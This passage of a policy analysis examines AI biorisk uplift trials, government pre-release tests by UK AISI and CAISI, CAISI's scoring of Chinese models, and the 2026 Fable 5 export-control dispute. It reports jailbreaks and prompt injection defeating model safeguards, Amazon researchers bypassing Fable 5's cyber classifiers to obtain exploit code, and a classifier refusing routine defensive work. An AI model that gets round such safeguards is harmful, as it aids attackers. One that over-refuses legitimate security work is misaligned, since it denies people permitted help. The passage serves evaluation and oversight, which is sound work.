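The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic measures uplift as the ratio of the average scores, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. In its threat analysis, Anthropic had set the acceptable limit at 2.8 and the start of significant additional risk at 5. Opus 4 was below the limit, and every participant's plan still contained critical failures, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the dangerous level.

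The small sample supports that judgement. Anthropic puts plus or minus 13 percentage points on both the Opus 4 and control averages but does not say what that figure measures. If it is the standard deviation and each group had nine people, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the Opus 4 average to the control average is roughly 1.8 to 4. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been above 2.8.

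The upper limit, a ratio of 5, was badly chosen for this trial because no model could have reached it. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone using Opus 4 would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the average scores, it was also impossible to meet, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial could have cleared Opus 4, but on these definitions it could not have shown that the model was dangerous.

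Anthropic also had other evidence, which pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's limit | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant risk from 5 | 2.53 |
| Two long virology tasks, done by the model alone | Dangerous level ruled out below 50%; reached above 80% | 83% and 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the limit, as the previous model was |
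| 33 questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Deloitte specialists questioning the model for three days | No fixed limit | Substantially more risk in some parts of the process |

Anthropic relied more on the improvement over its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, than on the first and fourth rows, which a company that wanted to avoid new safeguards could have cited. Sonnet 3.7's uplift was 1.53 under the same scoring rules. Sonnet 4 had improved less, and Anthropic released it with only the basic protections.

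In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published three weeks after the release, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether the tests used in the Opus 4 decision measure the real danger. Anthropic had already conceded in the system card that written plans are a much weaker proxy than real-world conditions, and that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world. It still kept a similar limit for the written test, to err on the side of caution.

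### Safeguards without a verdict

Anthropic released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections while stating that it had not determined whether the model needed them. The trial was one reason for this, though perhaps not the main one. Anthropic writes in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that after releasing Sonnet 3.7 it had already decided to protect its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established a need. It wanted the safeguards ready in time and expected to improve them through use. The tests helped determine that Sonnet 4 did not need the ASL-3 protections and that Opus 4 did not need the stricter protections of the next level.

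Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, the safeguards stay on if a trial is inconclusive, so the burden of proof is on the company. This gives a company that wants to keep them off a reason to run a larger trial, and it leaves the public less exposed to the weaknesses of a small one.

This rule works well when safeguards have small drawbacks compared with the harm they might prevent. Anthropic expected its filters to add moderate computing costs and sometimes block legitimate questions, but it could remove them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the level. The rule would be much harder to follow if the only adequate safeguard were to withhold the model.

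OpenAI took a similar position in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having "High" biological capability under its Preparedness Framework and turned on the corresponding safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies thus treated uncertainty as sufficient reason for safeguards, but they differed in the evidence they published. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July 2025 comparison of seven AI developers, lists one uplift trial for Anthropic and none for OpenAI.

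A developer that applies safeguards without deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold is also under much less pressure to decide. In September 2026, 16 months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model had crossed the threshold, and continued to treat its leading models as if they had. It also wrote that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant safeguards are already in place. That is a sensible use of testers' time, but outsiders learn less about how dangerous the models are.

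The decision did not ensure that the filters covered everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms through which Anthropic collects human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The public knows about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it. A company can use tests before release to decide which safeguards to use, but someone still has to check that the safeguards are running.

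### Later trials and a higher level

Later in 2025, Anthropic began to study people with more training. In its trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, and those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. The ratio for Opus 4 was higher, at 2.53, but the two can't show which model was more helpful because the participants and the task were different. A control group of experts may also score higher, which leaves less room for a large ratio.

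Anthropic repeated the task for Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that it gave to a few partners in April 2026. The model's system card lists the group sizes and includes the earlier trial for comparison.

| Group | Size | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
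| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The new trial had 28 human participants, including six in a control group that had only the internet. Its size is sometimes given as 33, which also counts the five runs in which the model worked alone. The main comparison was between people with Mythos Preview and the control group, 18 people in total. Secondary accounts report average scores of 0.64 out of 1 for the Mythos Preview group and 0.37 for the control group, although readings of the card's chart differ on the second figure.

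Anthropic reports that the protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than the control group's. By the usual formula, a comparison of 12 people with six has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, nearly twice what statisticians call large. The result is good evidence that the model helped, but the trial was too small to measure precisely how much. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people using its predecessor, perhaps because they had three days instead of four for the same 16 hours of work, or because ten people are too few for a reliable ranking.

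Any one of the 18 listed mistakes would have caused the procedure to fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 of these mistakes, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic still applied strong filters to Mythos Preview. The model working alone did about as well as biologists using it, which suggests that companies could replace some human trials with cheaper automated runs. But the automated runs had extra tools, and without a human control group they would not show what the model adds.

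Although these trials were short, they took longer than the automated tests, so Anthropic had to run them on an earlier version of Mythos Preview. It then used the automated tests to argue that the earlier and final versions had comparable abilities. For Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June 2026, Anthropic did not directly compare the version used in the human studies with the final one, but expected them to be broadly similar.

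By then, the harder question was whether a model had reached a higher level, at which it could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon. The strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise in protecting crops from a hypothetical disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in the relevant field, were each paired with an expert in using language models and given 16 hours and access to Mythos 5. Two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all the specialist teams, and expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

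Specialists had no visible advantage over generalists in this exercise, which is worrying, but three teams on each side are too few to establish that. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September with two specialist and three generalist teams, the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Every team in both exercises used the model, so neither exercise measured uplift, the difference the model made to a team's performance. Seven of the nine September participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but such opinions can be wrong, as METR found when programmers misjudged how AI affected their work.

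Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was "near the border" of the higher level but had not crossed it, partly because it was weak at original ideas and often failed to challenge flawed plans. In a separate trial, five teams of three used the model to write attack scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. The company still added filters that limit advanced biological research in Claude Fable 5, the public version, and planned to give vetted researchers access without those limits. It kept this division in later versions. *Claude Mythos 5.2* still cites biology as an area where a model this capable could be misused.

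Anthropic's written policy set a less strict burden of proof after a February 2026 revision, which put more weight on an overall assessment of risk and less on whether each test rules a capability level in or out. Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic would have had difficulty describing a model near the threshold as "sufficiently far below" it. The new approach allows more kinds of evidence, which Anthropic needs now that models pass most of its automated tests. It also leaves more to the company's judgement, as Anthropic acknowledged in the Mythos Preview card.

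### What companies leave out

Readers can criticise Anthropic's trials because it publishes group sizes, limits and results that most developers do not. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists no uplift trials for Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. Meta had said it tested whether its open-weight model Llama 4 would give attackers uplift, but it did not publish the number of participants or a result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Meta ran a careful trial with a reassuring result or just had a few conversations with an expert. Meta also can't recall the weights if its test missed something.

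Anthropic also withholds some limits and results because they could help an attacker, but it gives its complete assessment to outside testing partners. That risk is a good reason to keep the plans and scoring rules secret, but a weaker reason to withhold group sizes, average scores and confidence intervals, which would help an attacker very little.

Changes in what a company measures can also hide a trend. Anthropic reported a ratio of scores for Opus 4 but emphasised critical failures for Mythos Preview, and its participants changed from people without specialist training to biologists with doctorates. It also drops tests that its models have already passed. Each change is defensible, but together they leave no series of results showing how uplift has changed since May 2025.

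The September 2026 card has no results from a comparison with an internet-only group. Anthropic writes in the card that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. That is a good reason to skip a study, but Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, so modest gains could add up unmeasured over several releases.

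### Companies judging their own models

A developer that tests its own model has a conflict of interest at every step. It defines what counts as dangerous, designs the test, sets the acceptable result and decides whether to release a product on which it has spent heavily. A biased company could get a passing result without falsifying anything, by giving participants too little time, recruiting people who use chatbots poorly, or treating a borderline result as a pass.

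Anthropic's handling of Opus 4 is evidence against the crudest version of this objection, since the company got a result within its own limit and chose not to rely on it. But the safeguards allowed the release to go ahead, so this case doesn't show how a company would behave if an unfavourable result meant cancelling a product.

The companies mainly reply that outsiders take part in the tests. Deloitte scored the Opus 4 trial, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped develop several of the automated tests. For nuclear risks, Anthropic relies on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which gives the company only summary results and guidance. Government agencies also test some models before release. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that governments require developers to use external evaluators and to disclose results and incidents.

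Outsiders can help with a test without independently checking its conclusion. Anthropic ran most of its 2026 evaluations in-house, and critics of the September card object that it reported no independent assessment of its biological conclusion, although outsiders had examined other risks. That conclusion depended heavily on a few experts' opinions. Of three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. With so few raters, whoever chooses the experts could change the overall result.

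An outside organisation with enough access can review a developer's claims more thoroughly and publicly disagree with them. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR non-public material, and METR still concluded in its original review that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review did not cover biology. METR posted it in May, three months after the report, which is too slow for a company that plans to release a model within weeks.

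## Government model tests finished in days or weeks

Developers that let government testers examine a closed model before launch usually give them access late. In autumn 2024, UK AISI and CAISI, then the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), ran their first joint pre-release tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested OpenAI's o1 soon afterwards.

The institutes gave each company their findings before the model's release but published them afterward. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* came out 28 days after Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* came out 13 days after OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), dated the day of the launch, mentions the tests but not their results.

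In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said they had "a limited period of access" but did not give the number of days. They expected ordinary users to find ways of improving the model's performance and bypassing its safeguards that the testers had no time to discover. They also warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate to release.

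Most results were comparisons with models already on sale. Claude solved 13 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, and the best earlier model solved 14. The standard error on Claude's score is about seven percentage points, so this difference is too small to show which model was better. The result on safeguards was clearer, since publicly known tricks bypassed the safeguards in most cases.

The o1 test shows how haste can affect results. The early version the institutes received often made mistakes when using software tools. Staff adapted their own software to help it recover, reran the full set of tests, and warned that a better-tuned version might score higher. The published figures for one group of UK AISI's cybersecurity tasks also disagree. The summary gives o1 36% and the best earlier model 46%, whereas the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives both 46%.

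*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators still tend to get days rather than weeks, which leaves little time to design tests for a particular model or to fix faults and start again. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen, UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Opus 4.6 in early 2026. CAISI had a week with each. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests.

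### Chinese models after their release

CAISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. These tests happen after release, so the results can only inform later US decisions, such as whether agencies and companies should use the model or whether to tighten export controls on AI chips.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study leading Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of how closely they followed Communist Party talking points and censorship. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quotes this request in a letter to the Commerce Department. CAISI's parent agency says the task also covers the models' capabilities, security and adoption.

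| Model (developer) | Released | CAISI's results published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 at most |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 |

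NIST's September 2025 study, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared V3.1 and two older DeepSeek models, including R1 from January, with four US models on 19 benchmarks. It reports that the best US model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, by the widest margins in software engineering and cybersecurity. One US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar work. The differences in security were larger still. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material it was working with. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, it answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

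Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but CAISI called it a modest improvement on V3.1. Most of the scores fit that description, but on one of the two cybersecurity benchmarks Kimi scored 50.5% against V3.1's 36.7%. On the other, both models scored 40%. CAISI also found heavy censorship in Kimi's Chinese answers and much less in its English ones.

The results on DeepSeek V4 covered capability and cost but not censorship, the topic singled out in the passage Khanna quoted. The programme's best-known finding was that V4 was about eight months behind. Khanna later complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship, and asked why the administration had reportedly blocked some CAISI assessments altogether.

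### How CAISI scored DeepSeek V4

CAISI committed in advance to a suite of benchmarks so that it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five areas: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and its scores then overstate how well it handles new ones. CAISI therefore included two benchmarks whose tasks are not public. One was PortBench, its own test of whether a model can rewrite software in another programming language. The other was a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, though a few outside organisations may have seen them.

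CAISI ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its own setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark. When models worked as agents, taking many steps with software tools, CAISI gave each one the same surrounding software and the same budget of weighted tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the ones it writes count most heavily toward the budget. The limit was one million weighted tokens for PortBench and the cybersecurity challenges, and 500,000 for the other software benchmark.

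Equal token budgets make the models' work comparable, but they can cost different amounts. Someone who pays less per token for one model can afford to let it try for longer.

CAISI then reduced each model's results to one ability score. It borrowed the method from item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. The probability *p* that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability *θ* and the task's difficulty *δ*:

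*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*)

The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, some older than the nine it used for V4. It gave the five areas equal weight and divided each area's weight equally among its benchmarks.

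Under this formula, a model's odds of solving a task are e raised to the power *θ* − *δ*. When two models attempt the same task, *δ* cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI published the abilities on a scale where a 200-point increase triples the odds.

DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1260. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200:

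3^(460 ÷ 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are therefore about 12 times V4's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a scale on which 400 points means a tenfold increase in the odds, which gives about 14 times. The difference comes from rounding, since a tenfold increase per 400 points is slightly more than a threefold increase per 200.

Odds of 12 to 1 can mean a large or a small difference in success rates. If V4 solves a task 10% of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 58% chance of solving it. If V4 solves a task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5's chance is 99%, and the two models look almost equal.

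### From points to months

To express the gap in time, CAISI plotted each model's ability against its release date. It fitted one straight line to the leading US models and another to the leading Chinese ones, counting a model as leading if it beat every earlier model from the same country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which is how long ago US models were at the level Chinese models have now reached. CAISI estimated this at roughly eight months. That is consistent with V4 performing about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

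Converting points to months depends on how fast US models are improving. If GPT-5 was at about 800 points and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 eight months later, the US frontier rose by nearly 58 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error on V4's score, 28 points either way, equals about half a month. If US progress had been 40 points a month, the same 460 points would have meant a lag of more than 11 months. The lag in months can therefore change because of the pace of US progress as well as the progress of Chinese models.

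The figure is also less certain than the margin of error suggests, because the margin doesn't account for the choice of benchmarks or the assumption that a single ability explains all the results. Lambert (2026) objects in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single figure for the gap between open and closed models hides which capabilities they have. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an online analysis of a similar index, uses four abilities instead of one because benchmarks seem to measure more than one skill.

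V4's results give some support to this objection. CAISI had not run all the cybersecurity challenges on V4, so it used the ability model to estimate the full score from a subset. This shortcut is reasonable if a model's ability is similar across tasks, but less so if it varies.

### Two months or eight

In DeepSeek's technical report, V4 performs about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's scale, V4 was 199 points below Opus 4.6, so Opus had about three times the odds of success on a given task. Daily AI Bites' *US-China AI War Escalates* reports that DeepSeek put its lag behind the best models at three to six months. That is closer to CAISI's estimate than the lag DeepSeek's benchmark results imply.

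Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, also showed a much smaller gap between US and Chinese models. So did Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at a record low of 6% in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A percentage gap in scores and a lag in months are different measures, and CAISI's own data show how both can be right.

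| Benchmarks in CAISI's test | GPT-5.5, average | DeepSeek V4, average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 76% | 41% | 35 points |
| The other six | 92% | 88% | 4 points |

On the other six benchmarks alone, V4 appears to have nearly caught up. But three of those six are mathematics competitions on which both models scored at least 96%, which leaves almost no room for the better model to score higher. The eight-month figure depends heavily on the three benchmarks outside this group, which would carry half the weight if only the nine tests counted. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning each make up a fifth of the total but had only one benchmark each.

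Critics objected to the private tests because nobody outside CAISI can check the questions or the scoring. CAISI has a good reason for using them, since a test that developers have never seen is the best protection against training on the answers. But a model can also do badly on a private test because the test measures an unusual skill or the setup doesn't suit it. CAISI could make the result easier to check by letting an independent organisation run PortBench, or by publishing the tasks after replacing them.

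Test setup can noticeably change a model's score. In late 2024 the US, UK and Singaporean institutes ran the same model on the same benchmarks, and NIST reported scores up to about ten points apart on one of them. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, its mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt supplied by the developer. These differences are larger than the average gap on the six easier benchmarks but much smaller than the gap on the other three.

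The disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI doesn't imply that DeepSeek was unusually dishonest. SPAR's *Close, But How Close* (2026) compared developers' claims with independent results and found that self-reported scores were about five percentage points too high on average, with no significant difference between US and Chinese developers. The study put the US lead at 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the method.

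CAISI's figure was the better guide to how V4 would handle new and difficult tasks, but a company that wanted help with routine science questions would have noticed little difference between V4 and the US models.

### The cost comparison

CAISI also found that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a small US model, on five of seven benchmarks. V4's cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. Critics objected to the choice of GPT-5.4 mini because V4 might have looked much cheaper next to a large US model.

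CAISI explained that it had excluded US models that cost significantly more per token or did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. That model's ability score was 749, close to V4's 800, so the comparison makes sense for a customer who wants that level of ability at the lowest price. It makes less sense to anyone who accepts DeepSeek's own benchmarks, on which the natural comparison is with Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, so the dispute about cost mostly follows from the dispute about capability.

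The comparison covers fewer tasks than the ability score. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, and left out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons. Those were two of the three benchmarks on which V4 was furthest behind the best US model.

Some readers doubted CAISI's motives as well as its methods. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the agency had a political agenda. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had announced the 2025 results by saying "American AI dominates". But CAISI also reported that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and usually cheaper than its US rival, which an agency trying to embarrass DeepSeek would be unlikely to do. In 2025 it had reported the opposite about cost.

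### A gap that moved

*Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) summarised the V4 results as showing that open models were falling further behind the American frontier. But ten weeks later, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, a US model from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity, it found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which implies a lag of about four months.

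Part of this change may come from changes in the tests. The results for GLM-5.2 did not include ARC-AGI-2 or any other measure of abstract reasoning, where V4 had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points. CAISI had also added a harder cybersecurity benchmark. Committing to a suite before each study keeps CAISI from picking favourable results within it, but readers can't compare lags across studies unless the suite stays the same. CAISI could solve this by publishing a second score for each model based only on the benchmarks the studies share.

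Other 2026 estimates of the lag varied widely. In August, Khanna cited three to six months. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put it at three to twelve months, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months.

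### Arguments built on the tests

People who favored different policies could all cite these results. Lutnick said the weakness of DeepSeek's models in 2025 showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The security findings support such a warning, but the capability findings don't, because a less capable model can still be safe to use.

Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that V4 showed the US lead was holding and export controls were working. The eight-month lag CAISI measured is what one would expect if the controls worked, but Chinese companies might have lagged anyway because they had less money or started later. Attributing the lag to the controls would require an estimate of how far behind Chinese models would have been without them.

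Others used the same tests to argue for new restrictions. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official proposes that the government turn CAISI's measurements into standards and use those standards to decide which Chinese models American firms may host. This argument relies mainly on the findings about security and propaganda, so it would still hold if the lag turned out to be two months. The official opposes an immediate ban, partly because nobody can recall weights already downloaded, and partly because a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

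Khanna used the smaller gap to argue that CAISI needed a permanent director and should resume testing for propaganda. A smaller gap makes that argument more persuasive, whereas supporters of the existing export controls have reason to prefer the larger estimate.

### How fast a government can publish

Testing a model often takes less time than publishing the results. In the Just Security article, the former official recalls that the agency tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. R1 appeared in the September evaluation, alongside two newer DeepSeek models.

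UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot made the model available and four days before the date by which it planned to release the weights. The agencies found K3 well below the best US models but above GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how K3 would perform against well-protected networks.

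They saved time by testing only cybersecurity and estimating K3's ability score from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which gave the score a wider margin of error than other models' scores. On that benchmark they scored GLM-5.2 at 24%, while CAISI's separate assessment, published six days earlier, gave it 21.4%. The difference is small compared with K3's 32%, but it is another sign that a score depends on the setup as well as the model.

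The think tank's report asks the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major release. CAISI could probably run automated benchmarks in that time if it had prepared them beforehand and got the model immediately. It could not recruit people for an uplift trial that quickly, so it would have to infer from the benchmark scores how much the model would help an attacker.

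## Tests and release decisions in the United States in summer 2026

The US government can test a Chinese model but can't stop its developer from releasing it. It has more power over American companies. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models because of another company's test report. It lifted them 18 days later, after Anthropic had added a safeguard and CAISI had tested it. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an order for a more orderly procedure, in which agencies would test such models before release, but they had not yet set it up.

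### The order against Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block cybersecurity requests, including many harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates.

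| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide |

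The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. American organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost access to it for two weeks.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what led to the export controls. A senior official says in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Anthropic did not take the government's request to fix the problem seriously enough, and that its response destroyed trust. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear beforehand that this release would be the first test case for Trump's new order. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call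 included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

All these sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell who is right. But according to the official, the controls were a response to Anthropic's conduct as well as to the bypass, so better test results alone might not have prevented them.

### Whether the bypass added anything

The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Administration officials told Fox Business that the bypass gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic said on 12 June that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

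The dispute was about marginal risk, and Anthropic later tested its own position. On 30 June it reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including eight it named, could also write the one piece of exploit code. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* likewise described the abilities in Amazon's report as "by all accounts, not cutting-edge".

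Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and concluded that they did not show a jailbreak. In *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026), she describes the researchers' work as the kind defenders need. Moussouris is the closest the public record has to an outside judge, although Anthropic showed her the paper. Amazon declined to discuss its advice to governments.

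Anthropic's evidence is persuasive about the examples in Amazon's report. If weaker models can find the same flaws, Fable 5 added little by finding them. But the evidence doesn't show what else the bypass could have done. To find out, testers would need a set of flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. They would then count how many Fable 5 finds with and without the bypass.

Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but it has not published such a count. The administration has published no evidence for its broader claim either. CAISI probably had the means to run the test. When it assessed Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July, the two agencies scored leading US models with their safeguards switched off, according to their report.

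Anthropic is now drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria:

1. how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models;
2. how many different kinds of attack it works for;
3. how much effort it takes to turn the result into an attack;
4. how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

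The dispute over Fable 5 was about the first two. With a common scale, both sides would have known what to measure, but they would still have had to agree on who would measure it. The scale would also need a threshold for government action, and Anthropic points out that no one has agreed on one.

### Whether the new safeguard held

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says it stops the technique in over 99% of cases. This narrower claim is much easier to test, because testers can check a figure like this in hours. If a safeguard let through 1% of attempts, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of blocking 300 independent attempts in a row. A run of 300 blocked attempts is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

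The public knows CAISI's assessment only through Anthropic, which writes that the agency's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its results or said how many attempts it made. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but gave no findings. If Anthropic's account is right, CAISI thought highly even of the safeguards in place on 12 June, which suggests that the department acted without waiting for its own testers.

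A 99% success rate protects less well against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The real risk is probably lower, because Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse and says that what gets past the classifier isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. But the 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, and doesn't measure how well the model would resist a new one.

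Anthropic also doesn't say how often the new classifier blocks harmless requests, though it acknowledges blocking more of them in coding and debugging. CyberScoop reported that security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 refused routine defensive work. A classifier that blocked every request would stop the technique in 100% of cases, so an official who sees only the block rate can't tell whether the classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

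The controls ended partly because of the tests and partly because of commitments Anthropic made. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Neither side had to settle whether the original bypass was dangerous before the controls were lifted. The department can reimpose them if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

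Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but called the episode "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Ben Murphy, a scholar at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that it might lead other companies to keep more models to themselves or tell the government less about vulnerabilities. If Murphy is right, a hasty reaction to one test could leave the government without access for many later ones, since developers still choose whether to provide it.

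### The testing order of 2 June

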